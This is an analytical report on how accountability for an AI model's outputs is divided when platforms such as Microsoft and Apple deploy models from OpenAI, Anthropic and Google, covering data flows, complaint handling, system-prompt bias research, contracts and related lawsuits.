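# Who is accountable for an AI model's behavior when a platform company distributes it

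## Who controls what when one firm's model runs inside another firm's product

Many people use an AI model without ever dealing with the company that made it. They ask their phone's assistant a question or click a button in a word processor, and another company's model writes the response. These large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of text, and few companies can afford to train the best ones. Other companies have users through an operating system, an office suite or a cloud service, so the two kinds of company make deals.

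The model developer trains the model and supplies it to another firm. The platform offers the model to users through its operating system, assistant or other product. Some firms are both. Either firm may be accountable when the model invents an accusation or gives dangerous advice. The contracts that divide the work between them are mostly secret, so outsiders rely on product documentation, court papers, press reports and inference, which are not equally reliable.

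Assigning responsibility for software was already difficult before AI. Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computer systems have a problem of "many hands", in which no one person is clearly responsible for the result because groups produce the systems, often with components from elsewhere. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that online services have made this worse. Software companies used to buy components and build them into their products, but now they often rely on services that other firms run, and keep changing, on their own computers.

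### Three forms of partnership

In a hand-off integration, the platform passes a request to a model that the user knows by name and that its developer runs, as Apple's assistant Siri does with ChatGPT. In a built-in integration, the platform offers another firm's model technology as part of its own product, under its own name. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook, and the Apple models that draw on Google's Gemini.

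A hosted model is one that a cloud platform runs or resells and that customers pick from a catalogue. This adds another firm, the customer, which builds its own product on the model and writes its own instructions for it. The cloud platform can also control access to the market, because, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, a smaller developer may reach its market only through a larger company's cloud. The forms overlap in practice. For example, Copilot gets its OpenAI models through Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's own hosting business.

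Few firms fill these roles. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. The best-connected 10% of companies held about 80% of the ties between companies, and 84.6% of the ties that concerned AI models. These figures count only publicized relationships and don't account for money or numbers of users. The search started from 36 large model providers, which tilts the result toward them. Still, a flaw in one popular model can appear in many products.

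### The path of a request

Suppose an office worker opens Copilot in Word and asks for a summary of a personnel file. An outsider can follow most of what happens next by reading Microsoft's "application card" for the product (current as of February 2026).

The request goes first to Microsoft's software, which can attach text from the file and from other documents the worker has permission to open. The software also gives the model Microsoft's own instructions, usually called a system prompt. Microsoft calls this practice metaprompting, and one of its examples is an instruction to communicate in the user's language of choice.

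Microsoft then matches models to features according to needs such as speed or creativity. The card lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples. Developers influence the models mainly through training, before Microsoft selects them.

Guardrails are filters or classifiers outside the model that block or change requests or answers. Microsoft runs them on both the worker's request and the model's reply. If a guardrail flags either one, Microsoft can withhold the answer or steer the worker to another topic. The worker's employer also has some control over the filters, at least in the chat version of the product.

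The records stay in Microsoft's systems. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* covers Copilot Chat, which sends requests through the same coordinating software. Before returning an answer to the user, the software stores the request and the answer in the employer's Microsoft 365 account, where the employer can search them for an audit or a lawsuit. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the answer each open a feedback form that goes to Microsoft, and the employer's administrators can read what users send. The card doesn't mention passing any of this on to OpenAI or Anthropic.

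Microsoft can rewrite the instructions, tighten a filter, send the work to a different model or withdraw the feature, but none of these changes what the model learned. Microsoft credits "intensive training" to OpenAI and Anthropic and "responsible AI controls" to itself, which suggests that a model's developer is responsible for fixing faults in the model itself.

Some of these powers shift when an assistant hands a request to another firm's model. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, Siri determines whether a request is meant for ChatGPT or might suit it, and OpenAI's model then produces the answer. With the newer Siri AI, users must ask for ChatGPT explicitly, according to OpenAI's help page. OpenAI may log requests from people signed in to a ChatGPT account, but it must not store anyone else's unless the law requires it. Apple collects limited data about the exchange with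 ChatGPT, such as the number and approximate size of requests. Complaints, however, go to Apple, and users choose separately whether to share them with OpenAI. Apple may therefore hold little of the conversation that led to a complaint. Apple also lets users turn the extension off and, according to its *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, block it in the Screen Time settings.

### What one firm's instructions do to another firm's model

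The system prompt is the hardest of the platform's controls for outsiders to observe. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested its effects on six commercial models, one large and one small from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compared how the models behaved when the deploying firm told them who the user was with how they behaved when the user gave the same information.

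The researchers drew up 50 descriptors of people, such as Christian, socialist or union leader, based on the categories of personal data that EU law specially protects. They tested every model under five conditions. In one, the model received no information about the user. The other four conveyed the descriptor, either directly or through hints about tastes and habits, in either the system prompt or the user's message.

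In the first experiment the models wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, for each kind of user, and a separate program scored how negative each text was. Write *s*(*i*, *j*) for the score when the model describes group *j* to user *i*. The bias for group *j* is the highest of these scores minus the lowest, across all users, and the bias for a condition is the average over all groups. A model that describes centrists in equally negative terms to everybody has zero bias about centrists. Neumann and colleagues then subtracted the bias in the user-message condition from the bias in the system-prompt condition:

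| Model | Extra bias when the system prompt states the descriptor |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.003 |

Only GPT-4o-mini showed practically no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who prop up inequality and the exploitation of workers when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but it produced a bland paragraph about suburban professionals who value pragmatism when the user mentioned being a socialist.

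A second experiment used 40 scenarios in which models had to rank four cases by priority, such as for an organ transplant. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings moved further from the model's default order when the descriptor was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

These models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the numbers are weak evidence about current products. The system prompt named the user's identity and also told the model to answer in keeping with it, whereas the user's message only named it. Some of the gap may come from that extra instruction rather than from the position of the information, whose effect the researchers set out to isolate. With either explanation, a deploying firm can change what another firm's model writes by adding a line or two that the user never sees.

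### Answering, paying and fixing

People use "accountable" for at least three things, and in these partnerships the three can come apart.

Accountability can mean answering to somebody, paying for harm, or being able to fix the fault. Cobbe and colleagues define it in the first sense: an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, and the forum can impose consequences. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates reparation, which compensates for a harm, from repair, which corrects it. It also distinguishes recourse, which halts a harm in progress, and prevention.

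If the summary of the personnel file accuses an employee of a theft that the file never mentions, the employee might complain to the employer, and the worker who asked for the summary might complain to Microsoft. A regulator would probably start with the employer or Microsoft too. Law and contract determine who pays. One firm may have given another an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses from specified claims, or the contract may contain a liability cap, which limits what one party can recover from the other. The tendency to invent accusations may come from training at OpenAI or Anthropic, even though neither has received a complaint. Microsoft can stop the harm the same day with a filter, but it may have to wait for the model's developer to fix the underlying problem.

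European data protection law already produces a split of this kind. Cobbe and colleagues expect that a business using an AI service will usually count as the "controller" of personal data, with the main legal responsibility, and that the provider will count as a "processor" acting on the business's instructions. Microsoft describes itself as a processor for Copilot Chat. Yet the provider designs the service and often sets take-it-or-leave-it terms, while the customer typically has no access to the system it is supposed to direct. Providers also reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will, and they disclaim liability for what happens through it. Nissenbaum found much the same in software licenses of the 1990s.

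There is still a case for putting the first duty on the customer, since it knows what it is using the model for. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but having regulators also weigh what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. (Microsoft has helped fund this research and the group to which two of the 2023 paper's three authors belong.) The practical problem with this proposal is that someone has to find out what each supplier knew.

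### How far each firm can see

Cobbe and colleagues call this obstacle the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see what others do. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may not know who is involved further along the chain.

Even when two firms deal directly with each other, each may lack information the other has. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but may not know where customers will use it. The firm that deploys the model knows the use but typically lacks details of the training and testing. A serious risk assessment needs both kinds of information, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no firm has both. Checking customers' identities and purposes would help, as would monitoring for misuse, but Cobbe and colleagues expect such measures to extend a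 firm's knowledge only one or two steps further along the chain of companies.

System prompts illustrate the problem. The developer's instructions take precedence over the deploying firm's, and those take precedence over the user's, but each party sees only its own. Neumann and colleagues note that a firm that discovers bias in its product cannot tell whether its own instructions, someone else's, or the combination caused it. The combination can cause a fault even when each part passed its own tests.

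Hopkins and colleagues argue that this leads to a "nobody's fault" environment. A developer updates its model and introduces a new error into a product whose maker did not know about the change and cannot reverse it. The product's maker blames the update, while the developer blames how the model was integrated. Both explanations are plausible, few firms keep records good enough to settle the matter, and the person who was harmed is sent from one support desk to the next. Hopkins and colleagues base this on the structure of the industry rather than a count of actual disputes, so it is unclear how often this happens.

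This may happen less between very large companies. Cobbe and colleagues mainly had in mind small customers who accept standard terms, whereas a company the size of Apple or Microsoft can bargain for test results, advance notice of updates and a say in what the model does. A contract can let the firms that sign it see further along the supply chain, but it doesn't help users and regulators unless they can read it.

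## ChatGPT inside Siri: Apple and OpenAI

Apple and OpenAI keep their contract private, but their published privacy rules and help pages reveal some of its terms. OpenAI (2024) announced the partnership on June 10, 2024, during Apple's developer conference, and the feature reached iPhones late that year. People can send questions, photos and documents to ChatGPT from Siri, from Writing Tools (which drafts and edits text across Apple's software) and from visual intelligence (which answers questions about camera images).

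### How a question reaches ChatGPT

Apple ships the extension switched off. Once a user turns it on, a request that begins with "Ask ChatGPT" goes straight to OpenAI. For other requests, Apple's software estimates whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer. If so, Siri asks the user for permission to send the request, and then presents the answer. Users make separate choices for Writing Tools and visual intelligence.

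Apple promises to ask before it shares any information with ChatGPT, but it also lets users turn off these confirmations. According to OpenAI's help page *Apple Intelligence*, Siri still asks before it sends a file. But someone who turned off confirmations months ago may ask Siri an ordinary question and get an answer from OpenAI without having chosen ChatGPT for that question.

The newer Siri AI, released with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*), requires users to ask for ChatGPT explicitly. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in the new Siri app they can hold a finger on the text field, tap "Ask…" and pick ChatGPT from a menu. This moves a decision from Apple to the user. If the older Siri suggests ChatGPT for a question about medication, Apple's software has in effect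 recommended another company's model, and the user has some reason to hold Apple responsible for that recommendation. A user who picks ChatGPT from a menu has less reason to hold Apple responsible for the choice.

People generally see ChatGPT's name before they use it in Siri, but they may not notice the name in Image Playground, Apple's picture generator, which has also offered ChatGPT since iOS 26. iDrop News' *The Honeymoon is Over* reports that ChatGPT's branding there is almost entirely limited to footnotes, which the outlet thought read like an attempt to disavow responsibility for the pictures. This is close to a built-in integration, since a user could easily mistake the picture for Apple's work. A footnote can correct that mistake, but it doesn't settle who pays if a picture causes harm.

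Apple sends OpenAI the request and any attachments, along with the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. It hides the user's IP address but shares an approximate location so that OpenAI can prevent fraud and comply with the law.

The division of control looks like this:

| Step | Who controls it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the extension on or off | The user | Documented |
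| Choosing ChatGPT for a request | The user, though the older Siri can suggest it | Documented |
| Selecting the data that goes with the request | Apple, apart from the user's own attachments | Documented |
| Writing a system prompt for these requests | Unknown | None public |
| Producing the answer | OpenAI | Documented |
| Filtering requests and answers | Probably OpenAI; Apple's part is unknown | Inferred |
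| Presenting the answer in Siri | Apple | Documented |
| Storing the exchange and training on it | Apple's rules forbid both for people without a linked ChatGPT account; for others, their ChatGPT settings and OpenAI's policies apply | Documented |
| Changing the model | OpenAI makes the new model; who approves the switch is unknown | Partly documented |
| Receiving complaints | Apple, and also OpenAI if the user agrees | Documented |

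Neither company states in its user documentation whether Apple writes any system prompt instructions for ChatGPT, whether OpenAI writes special ones for Apple's users, or whether each can read the other's. This omission is important because system prompts affected the models that Neumann and colleagues tested.

### Two sets of rules for the same question

Suppose two people ask Siri the same question and both agree to send it to ChatGPT, but only one has linked a ChatGPT account.

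According to Apple, when a person uses ChatGPT through Siri without a ChatGPT account, OpenAI receives nothing tied to their Apple Account. OpenAI must use the request only to answer it, must not train on it, and must not store the exchange unless the law requires it. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations* states without qualification that the company doesn't store these requests, and that it processes them only to provide "a safe response" and to comply with the law. Apple's version is more careful, because a statute or court order could oblige OpenAI to keep text it would otherwise discard.

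When a user has linked an account, OpenAI's own policies apply. OpenAI may use its logs for training, and these may include attachments and the session history. Users can turn off training in ChatGPT's settings, and business accounts keep the privacy terms they agreed with OpenAI. Users can also move from one set of rules to the other mid-conversation by starting in Siri without an account and continuing in the ChatGPT app or on the website.

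It is less clear whose IP addresses are hidden from ChatGPT. Apple says everyone who uses the extension has theirs hidden, whereas OpenAI promises this only for people without an account. The difference may not matter much in practice, since OpenAI already knows who its account holders are.

OpenAI has also relied on the training rule in court. When Elon Musk's companies alleged that the integration gave OpenAI a huge supply of training data, OpenAI replied that it could train only on requests from people who had linked an account (Ars Technica, *OpenAI mocks Musk's math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*, 2025). Misleading a judge is riskier for a company than leaving an error on a help page, so this is better evidence that the rule is real. But it is still OpenAI's own claim, and neither company has described how Apple would check that OpenAI deletes what it should.

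Apple itself collects the number and approximate size of requests, along with information about what people ask Siri. If they have opted in to a program for improving Siri and dictation, Apple may also log the recording, the transcript and metadata about the response (information such as a time or a length). Apple could therefore have a record of the question without the answer.

### What OpenAI probably cannot detect

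The no-storage rule is good for privacy, but it probably makes misuse harder to detect. This is an inference from the published rules, because neither company has explained how it monitors these requests.

OpenAI can still check each request when it arrives, and its reference to "a safe response" suggests that it does. It can refuse to explain how to make a bomb without knowing who is asking. Misuse that only becomes visible over time is harder to catch. Someone might ask twenty questions over a week about doses, symptoms and a relative's eating habits, each innocent on its own. If that person had linked an account, OpenAI could look at the questions together, see what the person seems to be planning and close the account, but otherwise it should have no history to look at.

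OpenAI can read a request without knowing who sent it. Apple is better placed to recognize the device, but it seems to hold little of the content unless the person has opted in to extra logging. The two firms deal with each other directly, but they have agreed to limit what each can see, for the benefit of users.

It is unclear how much monitoring is still possible. OpenAI may keep counts or safety flags that contain no text from the user. Apple records the number and size of requests, partly to prevent fraud, and these figures could reveal a device that sends thousands of requests an hour. The exception for legal duties may also cover some illegal material. None of this would replace a conversation history in the poisoning example.

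### What happens to a complaint

Suppose ChatGPT, through Siri, tells someone to clean a bathroom with two products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. The user can complain through Report a Concern, Apple's form for problems with its products. Apple's *Report a Concern & Privacy* sets out the form's rules.

The report to Apple contains the user's description and attachments, which the user can edit before sending. Apple adds the device model, operating system version and language. Apple may keep the report in a form associated with the user for up to a year, or for as long as the law requires. It may use the report to fix the problem, to train its own models and, where local law allows, to bring or defend legal claims.

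If the user also agrees to share the report with OpenAI, Apple may pass on the request, any attachments, the answer, the type of problem and some information about the device, including its general location. Apple first removes the user's name and email address. OpenAI may keep the report only for a limited period, which Apple doesn't specify, and may use it only to understand and resolve that problem and related ones.

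If the user doesn't agree, OpenAI may not know about the toxic gas, even though Apple does. Apple could stop Siri from suggesting ChatGPT for such questions or withdraw the feature, but it can't retrain OpenAI's model. Apple could perhaps warn OpenAI in general terms without passing on the report. Apple's published rules neither provide for nor forbid such a warning.

Even a shared report gives OpenAI less information than a complaint from one of its own account holders. The rest of this paragraph is inference. If the user had no linked account, OpenAI should have no log to compare with the report, so it can't confirm that its model produced the answer or see what came earlier in the conversation. It could ask the model the same question again, but language models often answer the same question differently, and OpenAI may have changed the model since. When a complaint concerns Apple Intelligence,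 Apple's own set of AI features, Apple sometimes records the version of its own model. Its list of what it may send to OpenAI doesn't mention a ChatGPT version, although the list isn't exhaustive. Because Apple has removed the user's name and email address, OpenAI can't ask them follow-up questions or warn them.

The limits on OpenAI look like the result of negotiation. Report a Concern also covers Google searches made through visual intelligence, but for those Apple tells users that Google's own privacy policy governs any report they share. OpenAI accepted narrower terms, so it and Apple could also agree on different ones, such as a rule that lets OpenAI keep reports of serious harm for longer.

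Neither company is likely to find out unless someone complains. A user who fell ill and wanted to prove what ChatGPT had said might have to rely on whatever was still on their phone.

### Who changes the model

When OpenAI announced the partnership, it said the feature would use GPT-4o. In August 2025, Apple told the news site 9to5Mac that the feature would move to GPT-5 with iOS 26, which came out in September. OpenAI had already added GPT-5 to its own ChatGPT app in August.

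The delay suggests that Apple schedules changes of this size around its own software releases, and perhaps that OpenAI needs Apple's consent to make them. It doesn't show that Apple spent those weeks testing GPT-5, since a simpler explanation is that Apple likes to announce new features with a new operating system.

People who link a ChatGPT account get access to OpenAI's latest and more powerful models, so the model that answers them depends partly on what OpenAI offers its own customers. Two people with identical phones may therefore get answers to the same question from different models. If Apple does test the default model before a switch, the results may not apply to the model a paying ChatGPT subscriber gets through Siri.

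Developers also revise a model without changing its name, and these revisions can alter its behavior a good deal. Whether Apple receives notice of these updates, or can delay them, isn't public.

### The known terms, and the missing ones

Public information about the deal's financial terms comes mostly from unnamed sources. Gurman (2024), in *Apple isn't paying OpenAI to use ChatGPT*, reported that the deal did not include any payment from Apple to OpenAI. According to people briefed on the deal, Apple believed that putting OpenAI's brand and technology on hundreds of millions of devices was worth at least as much as cash. Both companies declined to comment.

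OpenAI hoped to earn money from subscriptions. Users can sign up for a paid ChatGPT plan in the iPhone's settings, and Apple takes a share of the revenue. iDrop News notes that it has never been clear how large that share is or whether it equals Apple's usual commission on in-app purchases.

In 2024 OpenAI was paying Microsoft to run ChatGPT on Microsoft's computers, so every free question from an iPhone added to OpenAI's bill. It also can't use questions from people without accounts for training. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to want users to link their accounts, while users who want privacy have a reason not to. Linking also gives OpenAI the records it would need to investigate misuse.

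Apple and OpenAI both deny that their deal is exclusive. They told a federal court so in 2025, and an unnamed OpenAI executive said the same in 2026 while complaining about Apple, with no obvious reason to help it. Musk's companies alleged in their lawsuit that the deal is exclusive, but no court has ruled on this.

The terms that would matter most after a harmful answer remain unknown:

- whether Apple tests ChatGPT before launch or before a change of model, and whether OpenAI must share its own test results
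- how much notice OpenAI must give of an update, and whether Apple can refuse it or go back to the earlier version
- whether either company must tell the other about a serious incident, and how quickly
- whether Apple can require OpenAI to block a type of answer, and whether OpenAI applies the same guardrails to Apple's users as to its own
- whether OpenAI has given Apple an indemnity, or Apple has given OpenAI one, and whether a liability cap applies

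Large companies often settle such matters in their contracts, so some of these terms probably exist. Apple's privacy rules show that it could get detailed commitments from OpenAI about data. Apple probably also raised the question of who pays for a lawsuit, but this is a guess.

### The partnership breaks down

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls taking Apple to court over ChatGPT's Siri integration* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that by May 2026 OpenAI was unhappy enough with Apple to consult outside lawyers. OpenAI had hoped for billions of dollars a year in new subscriptions and a prominent place in Siri and other Apple apps, but received nothing close to that. An unnamed OpenAI executive complained that Apple hadn't "even made an honest effort." OpenAI's options included a lawsuit and a formal notice of breach of contract, though it still hoped to avoid court.

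iDrop News drew on the same Bloomberg reporting, so the two articles don't confirm each other. It adds that OpenAI's own user studies found that the overwhelming majority of subscribers had simply installed the ChatGPT app and signed up there. Such studies could miss people who first tried ChatGPT through Siri and installed the app later.

A notice of breach would have to identify a promise that Apple broke. The executive's account leaves some doubt about whether there was one, because Apple had reportedly been vague about how it would bring in customers and had asked OpenAI to "take a leap of faith." The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE that OpenAI would probably have little leverage under its contract. OpenAI's reported complaints concern promotion and revenue. According to iDrop News, Apple had concerns about whether OpenAI did enough to protect users' privacy and was irritated by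 OpenAI's plans to build its own devices.

Apple sued OpenAI in a California federal court on July 10, 2026, accusing it of stealing trade secrets to help build hardware, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026). The other defendants are two former Apple employees who moved to OpenAI: Tang Tan, now its chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer. Apple alleges "a coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level."

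In early August, Apple asked the court to speed up the collection of evidence and to issue a preliminary injunction, which would restrain OpenAI before any trial. OpenAI responded in a blog post, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI publicly pushes back against Apple lawsuit after new filing* (2026).

The case is about hardware and has no direct bearing on what ChatGPT tells Siri's users. But Apple and OpenAI would have to cooperate over a dangerous answer, and they are now opponents in court. Their lawyers may want to review anything one company tells the other about a fault. There is no public evidence that this has slowed the handling of complaints, and the ChatGPT extension was still part of Apple's software in September 2026.

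### The xAI lawsuit

Musk's social network X and his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025, seeking billions of dollars in damages. X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) described "two monopolists joining forces." It alleged that Apple had shut out competitors by making ChatGPT the only chatbot integrated into the iPhone, and had refused xAI's request for an integration.

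The case concerns competition, but Apple's defense touches on its responsibility for the models it offers. Apple argued that the plaintiffs' theory would force it to work with every chatbot "regardless of quality, privacy or safety considerations," according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*. This implies that Apple is free to consider safety when it chooses a partner, and perhaps does. Someone harmed by a chatbot's answer might cite this argument and ask what Apple had checked. However, Apple's lawyers were defending its freedom to choose, and their argument isn't evidence that Apple tested ChatGPT in any particular way.

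Judge Mark Pittman let the lawsuit go ahead in the fall of 2025 but stressed that he was not ruling on the merits, CTV News reported. The two sides then fought over evidence. By January 2026 the docket had more than 135 entries, and the plaintiffs wanted OpenAI's source code, arguing that they needed it to show that Apple could have integrated Grok, or several chatbots at once.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the code, finding it irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. The judge added that the plaintiffs hadn't first tried less intrusive ways to get the information. OpenAI told the court that it had already given them technical documents on the relevant interfaces, the connections through which one company's software sends requests to another's. Those documents might answer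 some of the open questions about the integration, such as what the software sends with each request, but giving them to the plaintiffs didn't make them public.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple but keep those against OpenAI. (xAI had by then become part of Musk's SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI.) The filing disclosed no settlement terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). The next day, OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The judge read the settlement privately and ruled that OpenAI couldn't see it because it wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

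OpenAI was thus left to defend the integration alone, without knowing what Apple had agreed with the plaintiffs. If the settlement includes a place for Grok on the iPhone, for example, OpenAI may not learn of it until the public does. The claims against OpenAI were still pending after that ruling. A trial could make parts of OpenAI's agreement with Apple public, though the parties would most likely argue about exclusivity and have little reason to discuss safety.

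Regulators could also influence which chatbots Apple allows in Siri. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, covers virtual assistants, but Constantin notes that the European Commission has never designated one. Designating Siri could require Apple to open it to competitors. Apple would then have less freedom to reject a chatbot, which would strengthen its argument that it shouldn't be held accountable for what the chatbot tells people.

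### Extensions for rival chatbots

Apple has talked since 2024 about adding more chatbots to Siri. Gurman reported that June that it was discussing Google's Gemini as another option, with an agreement due later in the year, and that it had held talks with Anthropic. Neither chatbot joined ChatGPT in Siri that year or the next. (Apple's later deal to use Gemini technology inside its own models is a separate arrangement.)

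Expectations rose again before Apple's June 2026 conference, when the press expected iOS 27 to let users add other models, including Anthropic's Claude, through a feature reporters called Siri Extensions. Pritchard (2026) noted in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* that Apple did not announce the feature. Later that month, Mendes found only Siri and ChatGPT in the Siri app's menu.

Apple had evidently done some of the work. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports that in September someone examining the code of iOS 27 found a mechanism called Model Delegation, which would let Claude appear in Siri as ChatGPT does. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes a hidden settings page where users could choose which model handles writing tools and image generation. Hidden code shows what Apple's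 engineers have built or tried, but companies sometimes remove such features before release.

Hardy (2026) reported in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* that Apple released a test version of iOS 27.3 in early November that lets developers begin connecting their apps to Siri AI. These connections may only let Siri carry out tasks in another company's app, whereas an extension would let another company's model answer the user. As of that test version, there was no public sign that Apple had released extensions for rival chatbots to ordinary users.

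If Apple releases them, it will have to decide how much of its arrangement with OpenAI to repeat. It could require every developer to discard requests from people without accounts, or let each apply its own privacy policy, as it already does with Google for shared complaints. It would also need to decide whether to show Claude's name on each answer to a user who chose Claude in the settings, perhaps months earlier. Without the name, someone with a complaint about a dangerous answer might not know which company's model had written it.

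## Gemini technology inside Apple's own models: Apple and Google

Google's technology is much more deeply integrated into Apple's products than ChatGPT is, and users see only Apple's name. On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement (Google, 2026). The next Apple Foundation Models, which power Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help power a more personalized Siri. According to the statement, Apple had concluded "after careful evaluation" that Google offered the most capable foundation.

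The statement is two paragraphs long and contains nothing about safety testing, warnings of faults or liability. Apple declined to comment on the terms, and Google referred the broadcaster CNBC back to the statement, according to Daring Fireball (2026). The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* gives the price only secondhand, citing earlier reports of around $1 billion a year. If that figure is right, Apple is a large paying customer of Google, whereas it reportedly paid OpenAI nothing. It is not public whether Apple used that position to bargain for test results or notice of faults.

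### Five models and where they run

Apple presented the results at its developer conference on June 8, 2026. In a research post, Apple described five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google." Where Apple gives their sizes, it counts parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

| Model | Where it runs | What Apple has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters |
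| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more powerful devices | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time; used for Siri's new voices and for dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On servers with Apple's own chips | The main server model, built for speed |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | On servers with Apple's own chips | Creates and edits pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning, and tasks in which the model uses other software |

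Apple's System Orchestrator software picks a model for each request. For current events, Siri draws on Apple's World Knowledge Service. A wrong answer about yesterday's election could therefore come from that service or from any of several models, and the user could not easily tell which.

### How much of Gemini is in them

Apple's executives have been careful to distinguish the new Siri from Google's products. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, told reporters after the announcement. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, Federighi also said that Siri does not use the models Google offers its customers or the Gemini app's code, and that Google Search is not the basis of Siri's knowledge. Some of the confusion comes from the name. Lovejoy (2026) points out in *Siri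 AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* that Google uses "Gemini" for both a series of models and the assistant on Android phones.

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, told the same briefing that Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models." MacRumors takes this to mean distillation.

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers a large number of prompts, and engineers train another model (the student) to answer in the same way. Training gradually adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's words more probable. Sometimes the engineers can also see the probabilities the teacher gave to words it did not choose. Knowing that the teacher gave "ibuprofen" 70% and "paracetamol" 25% provides more information than knowing only that it wrote "ibuprofen." The student can be far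 smaller than the teacher, so the method suits a model that has to fit on a phone.

Subramanya's description doesn't cover AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable of the five models. He called its quality "similar to Gemini frontier models" but apparently did not explain how the companies built it. Apple has written that all the models shared "a common initial foundation" before it specialized them, and that it trained them on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs. Apple hasn't disclosed whether that foundation included any of Google's parameters, though the phrase "based on Google's Gemini models" in the January statement suggests it might have. Federighi's denial doesn't exclude this, since Google could have adapted a version of Gemini exclusively for Apple. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips for Cloud Pro, credits the models to both companies.

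Outside testing has found one sign of Google technology in Apple's models. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) examined Core Advanced on a Mac in October without opening its files, because Apple's license forbids reverse engineering. The model's tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model to process, has the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download. This is consistent with distillation, because a shared vocabulary makes it easier to compare a student's probabilities with a teacher's. Apple could also have started from Google's parameters, or borrowed only the tokenizer because it was a good public component.

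### Apple takes over the developer's work

When Siri sends a question to ChatGPT, OpenAI runs the model and only OpenAI can retrain it. Apple runs the Apple Foundation Models and can retrain them. It also filters requests, decides when to replace a model and receives complaints. Users therefore know where to complain, but the law on who counts as a model's provider or a product's manufacturer is more complicated.

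Apple accepts this role in its public documents. It describes a safety taxonomy, which lists the kinds of sensitive content its models should handle with care. It trains the models to follow it in many languages and runs separate guardrail models for particular languages. It also employs red teamers, who try to provoke harmful answers, and has native speakers refine that work.

Simon's measurements confirm that some of these guardrails exist. On the Mac, a separate process holds two small models, a safety classifier and an image guard, each with 300 million parameters. The system log also contains references to a list of forbidden output tokens and a component that cleans text. Because the safety models are separate, Apple can update them without retraining the main model.

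Apple published quality figures in June. Its graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 version on 23.3%. For AFM 3 Cloud, the split was 64.7% to 8.7%. Cloud Pro improved on AFM 3 Cloud by roughly 10% in overall satisfaction. Siri's new voice scored 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87.

On safety, Apple wrote only that its latest models "show significant progress." It gave no figure for how often the models comply with harmful requests, how often they refuse harmless ones, or how either rate varies by language. The graders assessed truthfulness among other qualities, but Apple did not publish a separate score for it. The figures Apple did publish describe models still in development in June, so they may not hold for the versions people received in September.

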